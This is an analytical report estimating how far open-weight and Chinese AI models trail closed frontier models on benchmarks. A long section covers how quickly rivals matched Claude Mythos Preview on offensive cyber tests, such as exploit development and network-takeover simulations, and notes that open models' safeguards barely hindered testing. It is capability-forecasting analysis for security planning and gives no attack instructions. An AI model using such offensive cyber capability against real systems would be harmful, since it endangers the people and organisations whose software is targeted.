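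Estimates of how far DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails closed models vary with the benchmarks used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on nine benchmarks, two of which it describes as held out and uncontaminated, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similarly short lag using the Intelligence Index.

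| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks reported by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| ECI, September 2026 data | GPT-5 (slightly higher) | at least 8.5 months |

Hidden questions can't fully explain the difference, because the ECI includes many public benchmarks and its results agree with CAISI's. The choice of benchmarks also matters. DeepSeek could decide which results to publish after seeing them, while CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 1 to 5 percentage points on the three mathematics tests. It lost by 16 points on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of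 abstract reasoning.

CAISI weights five subject areas equally, so the three mathematics tests together count for a fifth of the result. Abstract reasoning and computer security also count for a fifth each, with only one test apiece, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly on both. A different weighting could have produced a noticeably shorter lag.

The pattern was similar but weaker for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4, which put it 3.4 months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old. It scored 42% on PortBench, compared with the 60% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6.

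Some of the private benchmarks in the LessWrong study are not fully private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Closed models receive the ARC-AGI questions through their developers' own services, so those developers could in principle have seen them. Either kind of access could raise the closed models' scores and make the lag look longer than it is. The lag was longest on reasoning tests, but all three of those were private, so the data cannot separate the effect of subject matter from that of privacy.

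The LessWrong team speculates that open-weight models may lag further still on ordinary work, because large closed developers have more business customers and more feedback from real use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at SemiAnalysis, the research firm where they work. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their set of tests, but the staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

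### Other sources of error

Poor hosting can make an open model look worse than it is. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host Chinese models, to avoid sending their questions to the developer. These companies sometimes run the models with subtle faults, which the LessWrong team lists as a possible reason for the longer lag on private benchmarks. Faulty hosting can't explain the result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though, because CAISI ran that model on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The prompt can also affect scores, as GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

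The first model to cross a threshold often does so by luck. If test scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, a model whose true level is 2 points below the threshold still has about a 25% chance of crossing it. If a benchmark tests five such closed models and two such open ones, the chance that at least one crosses by luck is 77% for the closed group and 44% for the open group. Benchmarks usually do test more closed models, so the recorded date of the first closed crossing tends to be too early, which makes the measured lag too long. The LessWrong team acknowledges this bias but did not correct for it.

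Leaving out the first open model that would have reached a given score makes the lag look too long, and leaving out the first closed one makes it look too short. The LessWrong team dropped the results that Claude Opus 4.7 judged a missing model would have changed much, then restored some that the team thought Claude had rejected too cautiously. Epoch AI's May data did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but this did not affect the four-month estimate, because the model later scored below Kimi K2.6, which had come out four days before it.

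Leaving out closed models that no open model has matched yet can also distort estimates of the lag. In August 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that no open model had yet matched OpenAI's o1 models on WeirdML, 11 months after the first of them came out. A study that counts only waits that have ended would leave this one out. If it also sorts the waits by the closed model's release date, the lag will always seem to be shrinking, because a closed model released four months ago can't yet have a finished wait of more than four months. The LessWrong team avoids this false trend by sorting the waits by the open model's release date. Its average still leaves out leads that have not ended, so it doesn't fully forecast how long a new lead will last.

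All these studies use public release dates, although developers often finish models well before they release them. If the leader waits d_L days between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits d_F days, then

lag between finished models = measured lag + d_L − d_F.

Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also consider a 114-day delay between the end of Claude Mythos's training, which they assume was in mid-February 2026, and the release of Claude Fable. If the leader waited 114 days and the follower 30, a measured lag of 64 days would become 148 days when counted from the end of training. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that such delays explain why the measured lag has recently been shorter, because the delays are not new.

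People can also download some open models that they don't have the hardware to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that comparisons like these usually use hosted versions of the open models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and its recommended set-up needs 64 or more AI chips. On the Intelligence Index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

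### Is the lag shrinking?

The Intelligence Index provides the clearest evidence that the lag is shrinking. yaroslavvb applied version 4.1 to every model and tracked the 23 open models that set a new record among open models. Their lag behind closed models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and was between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

Cloutier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They argue that every benchmark suits the models of its time, so they divided the history of language models into three eras and gave each era its own tests. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first closed leader, o1-preview. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after 6 months. The catch-up time therefore fell by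 29% to 44% between these two eras, which is less than the halving with each era that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. In Mozilla's fit, task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Mozilla's published lag of 4.4 months is a backward lag, the time closed models needed to increase their task length by a factor of 1.74 (5.5 × log₂(1.74)). At their own pace, open models would need 3.1 months (3.9 × log₂(1.74)) to reach the closed models' present level. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

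The apparent decline in the lag depends heavily on where it starts. The decline in yaroslavvb's series starts from DeepSeek-V3, the model with the longest lag in that series. The LessWrong study found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, only 25 days after V3, and has grown since.

DeepSeek-V3's long lag also depends on which index is used. The Intelligence Index puts it level with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old when DeepSeek-V3 was released. In Epoch AI's data of October 2025, DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.3 and Claude 3 Opus 126.8. The first closed models to score higher than DeepSeek-V3 in that data were o1-preview and o1-mini, which were three and a half months old at its release. yaroslavvb warns that early models score so low on today's difficult tests that their ranking is unreliable. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew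 the same kind of chart with ECI scores and got a different curve, without the sharp fall at the end.

The comparison between eras has a similar weakness, because its result depends on which tests are used. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 fell short of o1-preview and caught up only with its May 2025 update. On Raschka's index and several benchmarks in the LessWrong study, R1 had already caught up after 4.3 months. If that figure is used for the reasoning era, open-weight models took longer to catch up in the era of agents, at 4.8 to 6 months.

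Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, explained why the lag on the Intelligence Index had fallen. The title jokingly extends the index's trend line to the date when the lag would reach zero. (Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.) Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis' benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the others it had grown moderately.

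A fall in the lag limited to programming is plausible. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, expected open models to stay close to closed ones in programming because developers can train on public code and check automatically whether a program works.

Faster progress by the leader can also shorten the lag without bringing the two groups closer in ability. When the frontier was rising by 6 ECI points a year, a follower 7 points behind was 14 months behind. At 14 points a year, the same 7-point gap is a lag of six months. Epoch AI estimated the gap at 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026, so its estimates do not show the gap narrowing.

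Kimi K3 renewed debate about the lag in July 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimated that the model had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated four months or more, with a median guess of six, and noted that the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Raschka's later measurement of 95 days is at the short end of these estimates. In tests of hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

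The evidence that the lag is shrinking is good in programming and weak elsewhere. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had short lags at release, but so did Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, at 71 days, and the lag grew again after that.

### Using the lag as a base rate

The average lag was a poor forecast for GPT-5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 3.5 months implied that an open-weight model would match GPT-5 in late November 2025. The first to reach GPT-5's score of 150 came out in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5. Part of the error came from the lenient 5% rule, which counts a model as having caught up before its score fully matches. The rest is ordinary variation between individual cases, which the interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months doesn't cover because it describes only the uncertainty in the average.

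The six-month average under the stricter rule would have been closer, though still two months too short. For a question about the ECI, it is a better starting point than four months. A question about the Progress Index needs a shorter lag, because the leading open models in Raschka's examples were two to four months behind at release. A look-back can still understate how long open models will take to match a particular closed one, because it stops at the first closed model with an equal or higher score, and the open model may still be below that score.

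A lag of about seven or eight months is a more reasonable estimate for ability on unfamiliar tasks. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly eight months on CAISI's trend lines, and Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test in September 2026. A forecaster who applied the two-month lag from DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks to a private test would expect the trailing model to reach the leading model's score about half a year too soon.

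## How soon rivals matched Claude Mythos Preview in cyber tests

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in their own products. About 50 companies had access in mid-April, according to The Decoder. OpenAI released a model with similar results on the first published tests about two weeks after the announcement. Developers of open-weight models still had not matched it after more than three months.

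### When the clock starts

The time rivals took to match Mythos Preview depends on which starting date is used. A crossing date is normally based on a public release, but Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's staff had used the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The first comparable Claude model to be publicly available was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June.

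| Starting date | GPT-5.5, released 23 April | Kimi K3, released 16 July (no match) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February: in use inside Anthropic | 58 days | over 142 days |
| 7 April: announced and given to partners | 16 days | over 100 days |
| 9 June: Claude Fable 5 goes public | 47 days early | over 37 days |

If only public releases count, OpenAI led and Anthropic followed. Willison (2026) noted on the day the first comparison appeared that GPT-5.5 was generally available and Mythos was not.

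The February date is the best starting point for measuring Anthropic's research lead. That lead should be measured to the date when a rival's own staff start using a matching model. OpenAI presumably had GPT-5.5 in house before 23 April, so the 58-day figure overstates its lag. For defenders, the lag should be measured from 7 April, when Anthropic's partners could begin repairing their software.

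### OpenAI's match

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability in two ways. Its narrow tasks are self-contained puzzles, graded by difficulty, in which a model has to find and use a single weakness. Its simulations are small computer networks, with no defenders, that a model has to take over in many steps. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

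Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that simulation, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, published on 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level narrow tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step simulation in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

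These differences are too small to rank the two models. Mythos Preview had scored 73% on expert tasks in AISI's earlier evaluation, so its own score changed by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5. In the simulation, the two models differed by one successful attempt.

However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published on 13 May, gives results for a newer version. It completed the 32-step simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had received this stronger version on 7 April, so GPT-5.5 had matched a weaker model than the one defenders were using.

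Ten attempts per model provide limited evidence even for these larger differences. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would get at least six of the nine successes on the first simulation by chance about 18% of the time, and all three on the second about 11% of the time.

A separate test, ExploitBench, supports the view that the April version was ahead. It measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, according to a social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the April version with a score of 76.5%. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI therefore trailed the early version by 16 days on AISI's tests and the April version by about 80 days on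 ExploitBench.

OpenAI and Anthropic reached a similar level in parallel, since OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement of Mythos Preview 16 days earlier. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's explanation is that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any company whose models are close to the frontier in general ability should soon have one with similar hacking ability, whether or not it aims for that.

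### Whether an open-weight model has matched it

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, based on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared these two with closed models that AISI had already tested.

| Open-weight model | Level on 70 narrow tasks | Level on the 32-step simulation |
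|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is further behind on the simulation than in the headline range. It scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking when it came out, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than seven months behind the frontier on this test. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model may stall through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

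Other testers found similar lags. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability on par with Opus 4.6's. An earlier study summarised in Clark's *Import AI 452* (2026) put GLM-5, an older model in the same series, 5.7 months behind.

These comparisons are all with closed models from before April 2026. They measure a backward lag, the time open-weight developers took to reach the level of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

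Kimi K3 provided the first direct check. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed the 32-step simulation once in ten attempts, which no open-weight model had done in AISI's earlier published tests. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, a model 161 days older. The early version of Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program runs, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models achieved this on about half of the 41 tasks.

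Z.ai came closer with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores that can be compared with those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws.

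| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 beat Mythos Preview on CyberGym but scored 2.8 points lower on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result means little, because the last four models in the table are within 1.5 points of each other on that test but differ by up to 24 points on ExploitBench. The 2.8-point gap is also uncertain, because the scores come from different testers. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 40.0% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table and 38.1% in the post that gives the Mythos Preview score.

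Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them in depth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Mythos Preview's advantage was clearest in exploitation.

Epoch AI has a version of its index for hacking ability, called the Cyber-ECI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 16 October) ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, at the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. Lags are usually counted from a model's release, so the comparison is probably with the frontier of January or February 2026, six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement and before Mythos Preview. Counting from the October publication instead gives mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes Mythos Preview's announcement.

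Open-weight models did better in two tests by private companies in November, but neither test establishes whether they had matched Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding planted flaws in web applications. That test included no Anthropic model. The testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. Mediafax reports that the DeepSeek model completed 21 of 31 objectives in the harder break-in, and the OpenAI model completed 27.

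By early December 2026, no published result showed an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview on AISI's tests. However, the lag is known only to exceed 100 days, not eight months, because the observation is censored at Kimi K3, the last open-weight model AISI tested. GLM-5.3 may have been able to match Mythos Preview in August, but AISI had published no comparison for it or any later open-weight model.

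A model can also be dangerous before it reaches the threshold. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

The best closed models have meanwhile moved well past Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model that matched it now would still be far behind them. In December, AISI reported that two GPT-6 models had taken over a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution, including the absence of human defenders and a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

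### How large the jump was

A forecast of when open-weight models match Mythos Preview depends on how far ahead of the existing trend Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that it was seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis on the blog Point Estimate, had estimated that it was 0.75 months ahead.

Epoch AI used a modified version of the ECI method to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. It then compared Mythos Preview's score with a straight line through the scores since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of that line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

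*How good is Mythos?* instead fitted a separate trend to each benchmark. A percentage score s can't rise in a straight line for ever, so the analysis used its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which have no upper limit. If the trend is a + bt at time t, a model's lead in months is

(ln(s/(1 − s)) − a − bt)/b.

If the log-odds on a benchmark rise by 0.1 a month and a model is 0.3 above the trend line, it is three months ahead. The analysis repeated the fits many times on resampled data and took the median lead across the benchmarks each time. The 90th percentile of these medians was 2.6 months for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's estimated lead was 1.36 months, slightly larger than Mythos Preview's, with a 90th percentile of 4.8 months.

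The two estimates partly describe different versions of the model. *How good is Mythos?* used AISI and Microsoft scores from the early version, because AISI had not yet published its results for the April one. It also had no trend for the 32-step simulation, because few older results were comparable. Epoch AI could include the April version's simulation results, along with ExploitBench and another new exploit benchmark, and these tests accounted for much of the jump.

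The median also hides a jump in only a minority of the tests. If a model is 0, 0, 1, 8 and 10 months ahead on five benchmarks, its median lead is one month, but its average lead is almost four months. Which figure is more useful depends on whether the forecast is about hacking in general or the skills that improved most.

*How good is Mythos?* treated CyberGym as the strongest evidence for a small jump, because Mythos Preview was almost exactly on the trend line and the benchmark appeared to have room for improvement. Epoch AI thought the benchmark was close to its ceiling, because some tasks are described too vaguely for any model to complete as intended. If the highest achievable score is 85%, the gap in log-odds between Mythos Preview's 83.1% and GPT-5.5's 81.8% is about six times as large as with a ceiling of 100%. Later scores support Epoch AI's view, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did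 far better than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but less than a point better on CyberGym.

AISI's trend data also suggests a real jump. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. AISI could not say by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. It was also unsure whether the two results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

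Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for exploit development, because it covers the version that partners received and uses tests on which the top scores are further from the maximum. It is still very uncertain and depends on the starting date. *How good is Mythos?* pointed out that other models are dated from general availability and Mythos Preview from its announcement. Dating Mythos Preview from Fable 5's release would reduce Epoch AI's estimate from seven months to about five. GPT-5.5 was also four to five times cheaper per token (the unit of text that models process), so it might have done better than Mythos Preview on an equal budget.

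The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of a better model from that of more spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program.

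The disagreement has a large effect on forecasts. If open-weight models keep following the old trend with a lag of four to seven months, they will reach Mythos Preview's level after that lag plus the number of months by which Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

| Size of the jump | Forward lag | Expected match, counting from 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 months (*How good is Mythos?*) | 4.75 to 7.75 months | late August to late November 2026 |
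| 3 months (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 7 to 10 months | November 2026 to February 2027 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 11 to 14 months | March to June 2027 |
| 13 months (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 17 to 20 months | September to December 2027 |

Applying AISI's four to seven months gives an expected match between August and November 2026, almost the same dates as in the first row. That period has passed without a demonstrated match, which is some evidence against a small jump. The evidence would be stronger if AISI had published results for the open-weight models released since July.

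The table's dates for a seven-month jump may be too late because they don't allow for open-weight models making jumps of their own, as GLM-5.3 evidently did. It scored 30 points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, which came out only 59 days earlier. Z.ai built both from the same base model, so the whole gain came from additional training.

### Different base rates for different rivals

OpenAI's quick match is a poor guide to when an open-weight model will catch up. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard with an average wait of 16 days would have predicted a 99.8% chance that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview before Kimi K3 arrived. Using open-weight delays to predict OpenAI's match is almost as misleading. Open-weight models took eight months to match GPT-5, and a constant hazard with that average wait gives only a 6% chance of a match within the 16 days OpenAI took.

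For a well-funded closed rival, a better starting point is how long other developers took to match earlier leaders' scores on the ECI, a median of 104 days. OpenAI matched the April version of Mythos Preview after 80 days, which is close to that median, and the early version after 16 days, which equals the shortest wait among those earlier leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic were training models of similar general ability at the same time, so a forecaster in early April should have put substantial probability on a match within weeks.

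Open-weight developers are further behind, so a forecast for them should assume a longer lag and allow for the size of the jump. Restricted access to Mythos Preview may also have slowed them, because they could not study its answers or train on them. That obstacle was probably temporary, since GPT-5.5 was on general sale from April. Z.ai also improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability by training it in controlled environments, which doesn't require access to a rival's model.

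The right group also depends on the forecast's purpose. When GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic lost its lead, but attackers did not gain unrestricted use of the same abilities, because OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5.5 and block accounts. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview would give attackers that unrestricted use, and the safeguards of the two models in AISI's July study barely interfered with the tests. A security team that must finish repairs before attackers have unrestricted access should plan around the open-weight lag, with some allowance for theft or misuse of closed models.

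## Predicted dates for a Chinese model at the level of Mythos Preview

Several people have predicted when a Chinese developer will match Mythos Preview in general ability, not only in hacking. The most explicit forecast is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a Substack article written a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It gives dates with error bands for Moonshot, Z.ai and Chinese developers as a whole.

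### Reading dates off trend lines

The method needs a target score, but Mythos Preview had no official ECI score. Anthropic publishes results on its own version of the index, so scaling01 converted Mythos Preview's result to Epoch AI's scale and got 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. *How good is Mythos?* had estimated 161.5. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 suspects is a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview, has an official score of 160, so 161 is plausible.

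scaling01 then fitted a straight line to the scores of the leading Chinese models, fitted separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, and extended each line until it reached 161.

| Trend line | Reaches 161 on | 90% band | Months after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11.0 (8.7 to 14.4) |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 (7.1 to 10.6) |
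| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 (6.6 to 12.5) |

None of these lags would be unusual. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American models by 4 to 14 months since 2023.

However, the three dates contradict each other as forecasts of the first Chinese model to reach 161. If the bands are read as probabilities, Moonshot alone has about a 55% chance of reaching 161 by 28 December, but the chance that any Chinese developer does so, including Moonshot, is only 5%. The expected date for the first of several developers should also be earlier than the expected date for any one of them. If Moonshot's and Z.ai's chances were independent, the median date for whichever came first would be about 8 December.

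The trend lines for individual developers are probably too optimistic. scaling01 acknowledges that Moonshot and Z.ai are the two fastest-growing Chinese developers, and that their risky bets have paid off. The steepest of several noisy trends is likely to reflect some luck as well as ability, and extending it assumes that the luck will continue. The combined line avoids most of this problem, but it doesn't allow for one developer pulling ahead. In July, a central date between the two predictions, in January or February 2027, would have been reasonable.

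### How a lag of five months becomes eight or eleven

Using the first available results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. That score is between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's backward lag was about five months.

The forward lag to Mythos Preview starts on 7 April, 3.3 months before Kimi K3 appeared. Kimi K3 scored 5.5 points below Mythos Preview's 161. Moonshot's score rises by 13.8 points a year, so closing that gap would take another 4.8 months, for a total lag of about eight months. The fitted line gives 8.6 months because Kimi K3 scored slightly above that line.

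The remaining 5.5 points are a sizable difference. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

For all Chinese developers together, scaling01 found a gap of 6.1 months between the Chinese and American trend lines. If the lines were parallel and Mythos Preview had been on the American one, the Chinese line would have reached its level 6.1 months later. The Chinese line takes eleven months instead because Mythos Preview was up to five months of progress above the American line, and any widening of the gap accounts for the rest of the difference.

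### What the error bands leave out

scaling01's bands describe uncertainty about the position of a line. A forecaster needs to know when an actual model will reach the score, and actual models are scattered above and below the line. Suppose n models came out at times t_i, with an average release time of t̄, and their scores have a typical scatter of s points around the line. The standard error of the line at a future time t is

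s√(1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(t_i − t̄)²),

while the standard error for the score of one new model at that time is

s√(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(t_i − t̄)²).

The additional 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line. For example, suppose ten models were released two months apart, their scatter is 1.5 points, and the forecast is for eight months after the last release. The 90% range is then ±2.8 points for the line and ±3.9 points for a new model. If scores rise by 14 points a year, these ranges are equivalent to ±2.4 months and ±3.4 months.

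Both formulas give larger values as t moves away from the data, so the band widens. Its upper edge rises faster than the line and its lower edge rises more slowly, so the range of predicted dates extends further after the central date than before it. For all Chinese models, scaling01's range runs from 69 days before the central date to 103 days after it.

The trend line is also smooth, while real scores rise in steps as new models are released. Moonshot's last three major releases came out in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so narrowly missing Mythos Preview's score with one release could delay it by about six months. Having several developers could make the date earlier, because the first model to reach that score is likely to be one that did better than the trend.

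scaling01 held Mythos Preview's score fixed at 161 when calculating the bands. If its true score is 158, a Chinese trend of 14 points a year would get there around 19 December 2026, and if it is 166, in mid-July 2027. This uncertainty doesn't affect a question that names 161 as its threshold, but it does affect one about matching Mythos Preview.

The largest omission is that the trend itself may change. Epoch AI found that frontier progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and scaling01 counts one or perhaps two such changes in about five years. At that rate, the chance of another change between Kimi K3's release and 7 March 2027 is 12% to 23%.

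Even so, the combined line agrees well with Sentinel's 73% chance of a Chinese model scoring 160 by March 2027. The line would reach 160 on 9 February, about 26 days before it reaches 161. With that date, scaling01's band implies a 62% chance by the beginning of March and 79% by the end. Allowing for the missing sources of error would bring both figures closer to 50%.

### Overtaking on one index but not on the other

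scaling01 also applied the method to Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the results look like a different race.

| | Intelligence Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's backward lag | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag between the trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Chinese models overtake American ones | in 2027 | never |

The article dates a Chinese model at the level of Mythos Preview to late 2027 in the main text but to early 2027 in the closing notes. It has Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February.

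Much of the difference probably comes from what the indexes measure. scaling01 regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Artificial Analysis chooses the index's weights by hand and gives 58% to agent tasks and short programming problems, the kinds of task on which Chinese developers have advanced fastest. In advanced mathematics, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on Epoch AI's FrontierMath.

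The cap on Intelligence Index scores could have produced the same pattern, since the leaders might appear to slow down just because they are closer to the maximum of 100. scaling01 checked this by converting the scores to log-odds, and Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of improvement than the American companies. The remaining explanations include luck, direct training for such well-known tests, the general advantage of following a path that someone else has found, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

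The choice of index also affected the estimate of Kimi K3's ability. Before any ECI results were available, scaling01 used the model's Intelligence Index score to predict an ECI score of 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. This implies about an 18% chance that Kimi K3 had already reached 161. The score later calculated from actual benchmark results was 2.8 points lower than predicted, a difference of more than two months of progress.

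The ECI is the better index for this forecast because it covers more subjects and doesn't depend on hand-picked weights. It may still overstate the Chinese models' abilities, since Epoch AI and the LessWrong team both suspect that open-weight developers focus their training more on benchmarks.

### Forecasts made by judgement

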